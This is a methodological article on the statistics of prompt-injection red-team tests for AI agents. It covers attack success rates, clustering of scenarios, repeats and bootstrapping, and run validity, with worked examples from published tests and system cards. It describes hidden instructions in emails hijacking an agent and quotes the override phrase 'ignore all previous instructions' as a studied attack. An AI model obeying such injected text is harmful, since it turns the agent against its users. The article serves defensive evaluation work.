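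C(n, c) · C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, c)

The factor (1 − p)^k then comes out of the sum, leaving the binomial probabilities for n − k runs, which add up to 1. A similar argument gives p^k for the second estimator.

In the email agent's test, n is 10. Ten runs contain 252 sets of five. In the scenario with five hijackings, only one of these sets has no successful run, so the estimated any-success rate at 5 is 251/252, or 99.6%. In the scenario with one hijacking, 126 of the 252 sets leave out the successful run, which gives 50%. The other 38 scenarios have a rate of zero. The average over all 40 is 3.7%, so the estimated probability that the agent resists five attempts is 96.3%. The all-success rate at 5 is 0.01%.

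Chen and colleagues showed that the shortcut of estimating p as c/n and calculating 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives results that are too low on average, and that a gap remains even when n is more than five times k. For the scenario with one hijacking, the shortcut gives 41% instead of 50%. It is equivalent to drawing k runs from the n and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same failed run can be counted several times. If the true p is 10%, ten runs and k = 5 give an average estimate of 35%, while the true any-success rate is 41%.

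An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. The 50% in the example depends on a single hijacking, and it would have been zero if that attempt had failed. Doing more runs than k reduces the error. For p = 10% and k = 5, the standard error within one scenario is 49 percentage points with five runs and 23 with twenty. The figure for twenty runs comes from using every possible set of five. Splitting the same runs into four separate groups and averaging the groups would give a slightly larger error of 25 points. Chen and colleagues used 200 programs per problem to estimate rates for k up to 100. Neither formula works for k above n, where testers need a model of how the success probability varies.

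Rupawalla points out that pass^k predicts the results of new attempts only under the conditions of the binomial model. The same is true of the any-success rate, so its estimate describes an attacker who keeps trying without learning from failures.

### Why the overall rate is not enough

Published results often include only the average ASR. A reader who wants the any-success rate may then put the average into the formula for a single scenario. For the email agent, 1 − (1 − 0.015)^5 is 7.3%, almost twice the correct estimate of 3.7%. The error grows with the number of attempts:

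| k | Any-success rate, scenario by scenario | Any-success rate from the pooled 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 14.0% |

The pooled calculation treats all 40 scenarios as equally vulnerable, so hijackings would rarely fall in the same one. In the actual test, five of the six hijackings fell in the same scenario. After the first success in a scenario, further successes there don't raise the any-success rate.

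The curve f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the values f(p_i) is therefore at most the value of f at the average p. Suppose one scenario has a success probability of 50% and another has zero. With five attempts, the rates are 96.9% and 0%, which average 48.4%. Putting the average probability of 25% into the formula gives 76.3%. For k of 2 or more, the two calculations agree only if every scenario has the same p.

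Pooling has the opposite effect on the all-success rate, making the estimate too low, because p^k curves upwards. For the email agent at k = 2, the correct estimate is 0.56%, while squaring the pooled 1.5% gives 0.02%. The benchmark by Yao and colleagues shows the same effect in task success. If every shop task had a 61% chance of success, the agent would succeed in all eight trials 2% of the time, but the measured figure was about 25%.

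At k = 2, the all-success rate is the average of p_i², which equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p between scenarios. Pooling therefore understates the all-success rate by this variance and overstates the any-success rate by the same amount. For the email agent, both errors are about 0.53 percentage points.

Jensen's inequality also explains why the shortcut with c/n errs in the opposite direction from pooling. Within one scenario, c/n varies by chance around the true p, and averaging a concave function over that variation gives a result that is too low. In the email test, the shortcut applied to each scenario gives 3.4% and pooling gives 7.3%, while the unbiased estimate is 3.7%.

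When only the average ASR is available, it still limits what the any-success rate can be. The any-success rate can't be lower than the average, and the two are equal if the attack always works in some scenarios and never in the rest. It also can't be higher than the result of the pooled calculation. An average of 1.5% therefore implies an any-success rate between 1.5% and 7.3% over 5 attempts. Over 200 attempts, the range is 1.5% to 95%, which is too wide to be useful.

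The pooled 7.3% applies instead to an attacker who makes five attempts and draws a new scenario at random for each one, for example by writing to five unrelated users. The same distinction mattered for the agent that read 100 hostile messages in one run.

### Uneven risk in published tests

In CAISI's experiment, the success rate rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts, which shows how far a real test can depart from equal odds on every attempt. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, the probability of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, and the second figure would be almost exactly 100%. The publication doesn't specify how the 80% was calculated, but the most natural reading is the share of cases with at least one success in 25 attempts. On that reading, the attack failed all 25 times in a fifth of the cases. Both figures could result, for example, from an attack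 that never works in a fifth of the cases and works 71% of the time on average in the others.

Other results also fall below what would be expected if every attack had the same odds of success. In the benchmark by Aleksandrov and colleagues, the single-attempt success rate was 27.8%. Equal odds would raise it to 80% over five attempts, but the measured rate was 40.4%. Anthropic reports results on a set of prompt injection attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, compared with the 38% that equal odds would give.

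Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 are the clearest example because they report both the share of successful attempts and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, had 200 attempts in each scenario. For coding, Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. Shade tried different attacks within a scenario instead of repeating one, so the scenario's success rate also reflects differences between those attacks.

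The table gives the results for the model with extended thinking (reasoning at length before it acts) and without Anthropic's extra filters for detecting injections. The last column shows how many scenarios the attacker would be expected to break if every attempt had the same chance of success. For coding, this is 40 × [1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200], or 27.

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected with equal odds |
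|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |

The agent is equally secure in both settings when judged by the average, but the successful attacks are distributed differently. In computer use, the 0.54% comes from 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. The attacker succeeded in 7.5% of attempts in that scenario and in none of the 2,600 attempts in the others. In coding, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios. The developers might fix most of the measured problem in computer use by studying one case, while the weakness in coding is more general. However, with only 14 scenarios, the computer-use test could easily have missed other vulnerable situations.

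In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic revised the Opus 5 figures, this time using runs in which safety filters could pass requests to an older model. For coding, the success rate rose to 2.68% of attempts, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose to 27 of 40. For computer use, the rate fell to 0.18% of attempts, with successes still in 1 of 14 scenarios. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how secure the product is, but successes are still unevenly spread across scenarios. If attacks were equally likely to succeed in every scenario, we would expect successes in practically all 40 coding scenarios and about four of the computer-use scenarios.

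A count of broken scenarios is hard to interpret without the number of attempts per scenario. In the July tests, Anthropic gave attackers only ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. The attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts, a far higher rate than in coding, but broke only 11 scenarios (9%), compared with 33% in coding. With 200 attempts per scenario, the browser count could only have been the same or higher. The email agent's 2 in 40 is also based on ten attempts per scenario.

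The two measures can also move in opposite directions when a developer adds a defence. For the older Claude Opus 4.8 in computer use, Anthropic's filters lowered the share of successful attempts from 7.14% to 5.11%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. The extra scenario may well be due to chance, but a defence that makes each attack less reliable without stopping it would produce the same pattern and would offer little protection against an attacker with 200 tries.

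Against a strong attacker, the any-success rate at a large k distinguishes poorly between agents. Anthropic's later card includes coding results for an improved version of Shade, again with 200 attempts per scenario and without the injection filters. Shade succeeded in 19% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 91% against Opus 5, yet it broke 36 of the 40 scenarios against Sonnet 5 and all 40 against Opus 5. Reporting the any-success rate at several values of k avoids this problem. Testers can calculate all of these rates from the same runs if they record the number of successes for each scenario.

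## Dividing the budget between scenarios, attacks and repeats

The company with the email agent spread 400 runs over 40 scenarios. It could instead have run 400 scenarios once each, or four scenarios 100 times each. All three tests use the same number of runs, but the company would learn much more from some than from others about scenarios outside the test.

### Planning the test

A test plan starts by defining the population, which is all the situations the final claim should cover. For the email agent, this might be every hostile email that reaches a customer who asks for a summary. The 40 scenarios are a sample of that population, and the testers should draw them at random from the kinds of mailbox, request and attacker's goal that occur in use. If they pick the scenarios they expect to be hardest, the measured rate applies only to hard cases.

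Testers need to sample attacks separately from scenarios. In the email test, every scenario has its own mailbox, request and hidden instruction, so the testers can't tell which of these made a scenario vulnerable. Testing every attack in every context solves this problem. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) did this with 30 attacker goals and 17 user contexts, which gave 510 cases. They tested Jev, a model that picks an action from a fixed list and writes no text.

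Testers should fix the number of repeats before the first run. Suppose a tester runs each scenario up to ten times but stops at the first hijacking, then divides hijackings by runs for each scenario. If the true success rate is 10%, the resulting estimates average 24%.

Each run should start from the same state. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) used a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment, for each of 1,200 runs. Runs should also be in random order. If all the repeats of one scenario run on Monday and the provider updates the model that night, any effect of the update will look like a difference between that scenario and the scenarios run later. Wu and Lim mixed their repeated calls across cases and counted any change of model version as a failure.

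The last step before testing is to write down the analysis plan, including the main measure, the treatment of crashed runs and the smallest difference that matters. Wu and Lim registered a prediction that rewording an attack in natural language would preserve its effect. The effect shrank slightly, and they reported that the prediction had failed. In one experiment, they had also set 0.02 as the smallest change in probability that mattered, so they could call a shift of 0.003 negligible even though its confidence interval excluded zero.

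### Variance between and within scenarios

Let σ_b² be the variance of the success probability between scenarios, and σ_w² the average variance of single outcomes within a scenario. With S scenarios and R runs of each, the variance of the mean rate is

Var(mean rate) = σ_b² / S + σ_w² / (S × R)

Adding repeats shrinks only the second term, while adding scenarios shrinks both terms. Miller (2024) derived this for language model tests from the law of total variance in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

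Both components can be estimated from the email test. For each scenario, the estimate of the within-scenario component is p(1 − p) × R/(R − 1), where p is that scenario's measured rate. This gives 0.278 for the scenario with five hijackings, 0.100 for the one with a single hijacking and zero for the rest. The average over all 40 scenarios is 0.00944.

The variance of the 40 measured rates is 0.00644, but part of that is chance, because ten runs give only an estimate of a scenario's rate. The chance part is σ_w²/R, or 0.00094. Subtracting it leaves 0.00549 for σ_b².

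The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²) = 0.00549 / (0.00549 + 0.00944) = 0.37

An ICC of 0 means that all scenarios are equally vulnerable. At 1, every scenario gives the same result each time, so a repeat adds nothing. The ICC determines the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance compared with the same number of independent runs:

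design effect = 1 + (R − 1) × ICC = 1 + 9 × 0.37 = 4.3

Dividing 400 by 4.3 gives an effective sample of about 93 runs, so 93 different scenarios run once each would have estimated the average ASR about as precisely as the company's 400 runs.

These figures depend heavily on the one scenario that had five hijackings. Without it, the estimated ICC is exactly zero. With so few successes, the ICC is a rough guide for planning the next test and shouldn't be read as a property of the agent.

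Even a low ICC matters when each scenario is repeated many times. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, every success fell in the same scenario, and the ICC works out at only 0.07. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the design effect is 15, so the 2,800 attempts give about as much information as 187 independent ones.

Published sample sizes often don't account for this. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, ran 32 attack cases five times on each model and reported a sample size of 160 runs per model. If the ICC were 0.37, those runs would be equivalent to about 65 independent ones. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* used 50 runs of each injection but only two tasks. At the same ICC, 100 runs over two tasks would be equivalent to about five independent runs, although the 50 runs do give a fairly precise rate for each task.

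### How many repeats to buy

If scenarios cost nothing and only runs cost money, the best design for estimating the average is one run per scenario. Scenarios do cost money, though, since someone has to write the emails, build the mailbox and check that the attack can work. Let c_s be the cost of a new scenario and c_r the cost of a run. A budget B then pays for S = B / (c_s + R × c_r) scenarios. Putting this into the variance formula gives

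Var(mean rate) = (c_s + R × c_r) × (σ_b² + σ_w² / R) / B

When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on R: R × c_r × σ_b², which grows with R, and c_s × σ_w² / R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

R = sqrt((c_s / c_r) × (σ_w² / σ_b²))

Suppose a new email scenario costs $20 and a run costs $1. The variance ratio is 1.72, so the best R is about 6. The company's test would have cost $1,200, and the same money could have bought any of these designs:

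| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Total runs | Standard error of the average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 57 | 1.62 points |
| 3 | 52 | 156 | 1.29 points |
| 6 | 46 | 276 | 1.24 points |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 1.27 points |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 1.41 points |

Any number of repeats from three to ten is nearly as good as the optimum, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are enough. The design with the most runs is worse than the one with 156 runs.

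*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula and reports the variances for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. The median ICC was 0.74, so even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14% compared with a single run. In the email test, where the ICC is lower, unlimited repeats would narrow it by 39%, and ten repeats would achieve most of that. Zhou and colleagues recommend running a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate the variances, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

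*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as first adding questions and then adding different wordings of the prompt.

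Neither of these studies used agents. The main evidence on agents comes from *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025). It used all 165 GAIA validation questions, which require reasoning and tools such as web search, and 50 FRAMES questions, which require combining facts from several documents. Most models answered each question 64 times. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. GPT-4o had the lowest value, on GAIA's hardest level, where it answered 6.6% of questions correctly. GPT-5's ICC on that level was 0.63.

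They conclude that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 runs per question on the easier material and about 32 on the hardest. Much of the reason they need so many runs is probably that their formula doesn't subtract the variation due to chance from the variance between questions. With a true ICC of 0.30, a formula without this correction gives about 0.48 with two runs, 0.36 with eight and 0.33 with sixteen. Their estimates for GPT-4o on the hardest level fell in much the same way, from 0.43 to 0.34 to 0.32. For the email test, leaving out the correction would give 0.41 instead of 0.37. With the correction, Zhou and colleagues estimated the ICC from two runs per problem with an average error of about 0.1.

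Mustahsan and colleagues' figure of 8 to 32 runs is also for measuring the ICC. To estimate average performance with a fixed number of runs, they advise using every available question before adding repeats. In their example, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 runs each. The example assumes an ICC of 0.83, higher than any they measured, but at 0.37 the reduction would still be 63%.

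Miller warns against setting the temperature to 0 as a substitute for repeats, because it can turn variance within questions into variance between them. For example, suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At a temperature of 0, the model always gets the questions above 50% right and the others wrong. This triples the variance between questions, which repeats cannot reduce.

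### When repeats are worth more than new scenarios

Repeats are more useful when the testers want to know about particular scenarios. To decide which weakness to fix first, the company needs the success rate for each scenario, and adding new scenarios doesn't help estimate it. If an attack succeeds in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the weakness, and ten runs have a 35% chance. An unbiased estimate of the any-success rate at k also requires at least k runs per scenario.

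The Spearman–Brown formula shows how well n runs can tell scenarios apart:

reliability = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

Reliability is the share of the variance in the measured rates that reflects real differences. For the email agent, it is 0.85 with ten runs, and seven runs are enough to reach 0.8, a common threshold. Wiedmann and colleagues used the formula to find how many runs they needed to tell agent configurations apart on their scientific tasks. With three tasks pooled, they needed about five runs when counting only genuine attempts and about six when counting all finished runs. For individual tasks, they needed about four to ten when counting all finished runs. An astronomy quiz required 54 when counting only genuine attempts, because nearly every configuration relied on the same weak specialist model and scored about the same.

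High reliability doesn't make each rate precise. One hijacking in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

Some scenarios can get more repeats than others. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a pilot to predict which tasks are noisiest, then gives them more runs. The underlying rule, Neyman allocation, makes the number of runs proportional to sqrt(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 50%. Applied literally to the email agent, this rule would give every further run to the two scenarios with hijackings. That would be risky, because a scenario with a 5% success rate has an 86% chance of showing no hijackings in three pilot runs. Each scenario should therefore keep a minimum number of runs.

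When scenarios get different numbers of repeats, it is also essential to calculate each scenario's ASR before averaging across scenarios. If the two vulnerable scenarios get 100 runs each and the other 38 get five each, with the same success rates as before, pooling all the runs gives an ASR of 15%, ten times the correct average of 1.5%.

Adding scenarios is the better way to discover kinds of weakness that the testers haven't thought of. If 5% of scenarios in the population are vulnerable, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing none of them, however often the testers repeat each one. For a sample of 40, the chance is 13%. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes the same trade-off for coding tasks, where each extra run on one task uses resources that could cover another. Its method selects all tasks and runs before any outcomes are known, and its intervals allow for the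 skipped tasks.

### Standard errors for clustered runs

The binomial formula treats the 400 email runs as independent and gives a standard error of 0.61 points. The cluster standard error treats each scenario as one observation. With p_i as the measured rate in scenario i and p̄ as their average, it is

SE = sqrt(Σ (p_i − p̄)² / (S × (S − 1)))

For the email agent, the sum is 0.251 and S is 40, so the standard error is 1.27 points, about twice the binomial figure. This already includes the variance within scenarios, which contributes to the scatter of the measured rates. Miller gives a more general formula for clusters of different sizes. On one reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. He recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

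If the claim covers only these 40 scenarios, the choice of scenarios adds no uncertainty. The variance is then σ_w²/(S × R), and the standard error is 0.49 points. The binomial figure is wrong here too. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in their data, where the pooled interval was typically half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the existing ones.

An ordinary 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from −1.0% to 4.0% for the email agent. A negative success rate is impossible, so the normal approximation has broken down. The cluster bootstrap avoids that approximation by resampling whole scenarios:

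1. Draw 40 scenarios at random from the 40 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten runs of each scenario drawn, and calculate the average ASR.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

This gives an interval from 0% to 4.25%. Resampling the 400 runs individually would break up the clusters and repeat the error of the binomial formula. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, pooled 95% intervals contained the true average 60% to 72% of the time, while resampling whole problems raised this to between 93% and 95%.

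Those simulations used 99 problems and pass rates far above 1.5%. The bootstrap does worse when vulnerable scenarios are rare. If 5% of scenarios are vulnerable, 13% of tests with 40 scenarios include none of them, and the bootstrap then returns an interval from 0% to 0%. A nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the true rate at most 87% of the time. In *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 resisted every attack, so every resample gave zero. The paper rightly does not treat the resulting interval as informative, and a different method is needed when no attacks succeed.

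Test cases built from a grid of goals and contexts are clustered by both. Wu and Lim's 510 cases combine 30 goals with 17 contexts, so they resampled both and kept the cases that paired a sampled goal with a sampled context. Adding "ignore all previous instructions" lowered the probability of the attacker's action by 0.032 on average, but by only 0.020 without the goal of dispatching emergency services. Treating the 510 cases as independent would have understated how much the result depended on which goals were in the test.

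### What three reruns can show

Many researchers run a whole benchmark three times and report the standard deviation of the scores. *SEA* by He, Han and colleagues (2026), the social engineering study mentioned earlier, shows how little this can reveal. For GPT-5.4 in one set of tasks, the ASR was 33.3% in all three runs, so the standard deviation was 0.0. For Qwen3-8B in another set, the average was 53.3% and the standard deviation was 11.5 points. These figures are not enough to conclude that attacks on the first model have stable results and attacks on the second don't.

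As noted earlier, the scores are consistent with runs of only six to ten tasks. Suppose that of six tasks, the attack always succeeds on one, never succeeds on three and succeeds half the time on the other two. The average ASR is 33.3%, and the true standard deviation between runs is 11.8 points. Yet three runs would all have the same score 16% of the time. The 0.0 and the 11.5 could therefore come from equally noisy tests.

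Three values are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured one to more than six times as much. For a measured standard deviation of 11.5 points, the interval is 6 to 72 points.

Even a thousand reruns would not measure the variance between scenarios, because each rerun uses the same ones. Reruns of the 40 email scenarios would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Dividing by the square root of ten gives the standard error of the ten-run average, 0.49 points, which applies only to those 40 scenarios. *SEA* argues that its 320 tasks make the overall scores stable. They may be stable between runs, but that does not show how much they would change with a different set of scams.

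### Near-duplicate attacks

Attacks can form clusters too. Zorz (2026), in the November news report *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, described automated attack tools that rediscover one trick thousands of times. The report is based on *PIPETTE* by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), which tested two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the combinations and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

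The researchers then used each collection to train the model to resist attacks, and tested it with three kinds of attack it hadn't seen. At worst, attacks succeeded in 47.5% of 40 test cases against the version trained on PISmith's larger collection, and in 27.5% against the other version. Across two models and two training methods, the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons, by eight, two and one cases out of 40. In the fourth, it gave the stronger defence by one case. The evidence for a pattern therefore comes mainly from one comparison. Zorz adds that the team picked the 40 cases because simple attacks already worked on them.

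The team also found more direct evidence of duplication. They used a language model to describe how each successful attack diverted the agent, reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring strategies, and scored from 0 to 1 how well these explained attacks from another source. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first 50 training steps. The team's own tool reached 0.60, but its training rewarded it for finding strategies that the same kind of score counted as new. Both older tools had incentives for variety, but these measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer satisfied its incentive by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

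These experiments concern training data, but duplicates would also distort a measured ASR. Suppose a test contains 1,000 attacks, of which 910 are rewordings of one strategy and the other 90 are split equally between nine strategies. If all wordings of a strategy work equally well, the effective number of strategies is

1 / Σ w_j² = 1 / (0.91² + 9 × 0.01²) = 1.2

where w_j is the share of attacks that use strategy j. The test then says little more about attack strategies in general than a test of one strategy would. The measured ASR could still be a good estimate of expected harm if real attackers used the common strategy 91% of the time, but not if they switched to another once it stopped working.

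Testers can avoid this by grouping attacks according to how they divert the agent, drawing strategies first and then a few wordings of each. If wordings also differ in how well they work, the variance formula gains another level. For one scenario with A strategies, V wordings of each and R repeats of each wording, it becomes

Var(mean rate) = σ_a² / A + σ_v² / (A × V) + σ_w² / (A × V × R)

Here σ_a² is the variance between strategies, σ_v² the variance between wordings of the same strategy, and σ_w² the variance between repeats. Only adding strategies reduces all three terms. The bootstrap should then resample whole strategies, with all their wordings and repeats.

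## Checking that each run was valid and correctly scored

More runs and scenarios reduce random error, but they don't correct a mistake that affects every run in the same way. If the email agent's mail tool drops white text before the model sees it, the attack never reaches the model, and 40,000 runs will show an ASR of 0% just as 400 would. Testers have to look for such faults in the records of individual runs.

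### Whether the attack had a chance

The first check is for exposure, or whether the attacker's text entered the model's input. A program can search the logged input for that text. Searching the mailbox isn't enough, because the agent may never open the message, or the harness may truncate a long one. Testers can then report two ASRs, as Rashidi did. The ASR over all runs describes the product in use, and the ASR over exposed runs describes how well the agent resists an attack it has read. For its browser tests, Anthropic selects environments in which the model always encounters the attack, so the two rates should be equal.

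An agent may also try to follow the instruction and fail because the task is too hard. To check for this, testers can give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request, using a harmless substitute if the agent would refuse the original. If the agent can't forward a code, for example, even when its user asks, the scenario is faulty, and the testers should fix it before the test begins.

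Whether the agent completed the user's task is a poor substitute for checking that a run was valid and correctly scored. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, ran 155 attacks hidden in skills (packages of instructions and files that extend an agent) and in the files around them. They also calculated the ASR using only runs in which the agent fully completed the user's task. This raised the rate from 15.5% to 24.2% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 41.8% to 34.8% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.5. The restricted rate shows how often an attack succeeds when the user gets a finished result and has little reason to be suspicious. It isn't a better measure of resistance, because the attack itself affects which runs finish. On 60 cases with GPT-5.4, Codex completed 50.0% of the tasks without an attack and 31.7% with one.

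### Which runs leave the denominator

Some runs fail because of the infrastructure and provide no evidence about the agent. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, exclude such repeats, which they recognize by signs such as exhausted credit, a dead sandbox or zero tool calls. They were checking ordinary task scores. In a security test, zero tool calls needs more careful interpretation, because the agent may have crashed or may have refused to continue after spotting the attack.

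Dropping runs can raise or lower the ASR. Suppose 40 of the email agent's 400 runs crashed and the testers counted them all as resistance. Dropping them raises the ASR from 6 in 400 (1.5%) to 6 in 360 (1.7%). Suppose instead that three of the six hijacked runs were among the 40, because the harness crashed when the agent wrote to an unknown address. Dropping the 40 runs then lowers the ASR to 3 in 360 (0.8%).

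A sound rule for excluding runs lists only causes that can't depend on whether the attack worked, and testers write it down before they see any results. If the attack may have caused a crash, the run still counts and is scored on what the agent did before the crash. A run that timed out also counts if users face the same time limit. Rerunning invalid runs keeps the number of repeats equal across scenarios, but if hijacked runs crash more often, it creates the same bias as dropping them.

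If the outcomes of invalid runs are unknown, testers can calculate the rate twice, first counting all of those runs as failed attacks and then counting them all as successes. With 6 hijackings in 360 valid runs and 40 unknown outcomes, the ASR for the 400 runs lies between 1.5% and 11.5%. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a defence for tool-using agents, excludes a result from its main table if more than 5% of its runs had technical failures. That limit is reasonable for an ASR of 40%, but for an ASR of 1% the missing runs could include five times as many successes as the test found.

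Li and colleagues' other reporting rules suit any security test. They report each rate with its numerator and the numbers of valid runs, invalid runs and technical failures. They count a run of the defended agent as invalid if the defence was never called, because such a run measures an undefended agent. Some rates apply only to runs that pass an earlier stage. If no run passes that stage, the table shows "0 eligible" instead of 0%.

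Runs stopped by a safety filter are harder to classify. Jin and colleagues describe a run of Codex with GPT-5.5 that the model provider's filter stopped for possible cybersecurity risk. The benchmark recorded the attack as not observed. Such stops occurred only with this combination and only in attacks on the software environment. In those attacks, Codex had an ASR of 3 in 26 with GPT-5.5, compared with 8 in 26 with GPT-5.4. The filter may account for part of that difference. The user's task in the example was to set up fuzzing, a way of finding bugs by feeding a program random input, so the filter might have stopped the run even without an attack. Counting the run as resistance makes sense for a claim about the whole product, provided the report also states how often the filter blocks legitimate work.

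### Runs with the wrong setting

A run can finish normally and still test the wrong thing. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports one such error and one complication in its prompt injection tests. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards, and the tests used Fable 5.1.

The error concerned extended thinking. Gray Swan found that earlier runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had in fact used thinking. A change in the default behaviour of Anthropic's interface had turned it on whenever the test program left the setting blank. The new card gives corrected figures, which also differ from the old ones in a second way, described below. These are the shares of successful attempts against Claude Opus 5, without the filters that detect injections:

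| Test | Label | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | With thinking | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Coding | Without thinking | 0.41% | 3.61% |
| Computer use | With thinking | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| Computer use | Without thinking | 0.39% | 3.57% |

In the July figures for computer use, thinking appears to make little difference to security, but in the September figures, attacks succeeded 5 times in 2,800 attempts with thinking and 100 times without it. Each July figure was based on thousands of attempts, so more repeats would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. Testers could have caught the error by checking for thinking text in the responses from runs where thinking was meant to be off. They should log the settings actually in force as well as the ones they requested.

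### Answers from a fallback model

The complication is that Fable 5.1 didn't answer many of the requests. When a classifier flags a request as a possible cybersecurity or biology risk, Anthropic's system can pass it to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. The September card is the first to include these fallbacks in all its prompt injection tests. The reported rate is then a mixture:

reported rate = f × p_fallback + (1 − f) × p_direct

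Here f is the share of requests that the fallback model answers, and each p is the attack success rate against one of the two models on the requests it receives. In the coding test, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, gave 95% of the valid responses recorded for Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those and on none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The formula gives 9.28%, close to the reported 9.26%. The rate published for Fable 5.1 therefore almost entirely reflects attacks on Opus 4.8.

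These results don't show that Fable 5.1 resists the attacks completely, because the classifier determined which requests the model answered. The requests that got through may have contained milder attacks, and they may have come from only a few of the 40 scenarios. In the same card, Fable 5.1 also resisted every attack it faced directly from a stronger version of the attacker, but the classifier had filtered those requests too. Outside testers can't easily avoid this filtering, because Anthropic now requires external tests to run with the blocking classifiers on.

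The browser test shows a similar gap, though a much smaller share of its attempts fell back to an older model. Of 1,100 attempts, 29 succeeded (2.64%). About 16% of attempts fell back, and these account for 21 of the successes. Calculated from the rounded shares, the ASR is about 12% with a fallback and 0.9% without one. On Gray Swan's benchmark of existing attacks, the fallback made no visible difference. One attack succeeded in 1,653 runs that fell back (0.06%), and four in 5,471 that didn't (0.07%). A likely reason for the contrast is that the attackers in the coding and browser tests had developed their attacks against earlier Claude models. A fallback rate measured with one set of attacks therefore can't be used to correct a result from another.

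A customer choosing a product needs the mixed rate, because an attacker can attack whichever model answers, while a researcher comparing models needs separate rates, with the number of runs behind each. Outside evaluators of the earlier Fable 5 faced the same choice, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* calls the two approaches "practical" and "pure". In Claude Code, evaluators had to find a separate log event to see that a run had switched to Opus 4.8. Through the programming interface, a flagged request led to a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on the fallback. A security tester who scored these refusals as failed attacks would get a low ASR even though the model had never read the attack.

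### What the fallback explains about Opus 5

The thinking error can't explain the rise in Opus 5's coding rate with thinking, because it affected only runs labelled "without thinking". The fallback is the obvious candidate, since Opus 4.8 produced 57% of Opus 5's valid responses in the new test. The card says the fallback almost entirely explains the gap between the Fable models and the more robust Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but it doesn't explain why Opus 5's own rate changed or show how many of the successful attacks on Opus 5 came from each model's responses.

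By the mixture formula, if Opus 5 still had a rate of 0.56% on the requests it answered, Opus 4.8 would need a rate of 4.3% on the rest to produce the overall 2.68%. That is plausible, since Anthropic had measured 7.03% for Opus 4.8 with thinking in July. It is less clear why the rise wasn't larger. Even if every success came through the fallback, Opus 4.8's rate on the requests passed from Opus 5 would be only 4.7%, less than half its 9.77% on those from Fable 5.1. The classifiers may have passed different requests to Opus 4.8 from the two models, but the card doesn't provide the data to check this.

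Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks, but its coding results with thinking can't show whether the rest of the test had changed. They are the same in both cards apart from rounding, including the number of scenarios broken, so Anthropic probably carried them over. The card also doesn't explain why Opus 5's rate with thinking fell in computer use, from 15 successes to 5, when adding a weaker fallback model should, if anything, have raised it.

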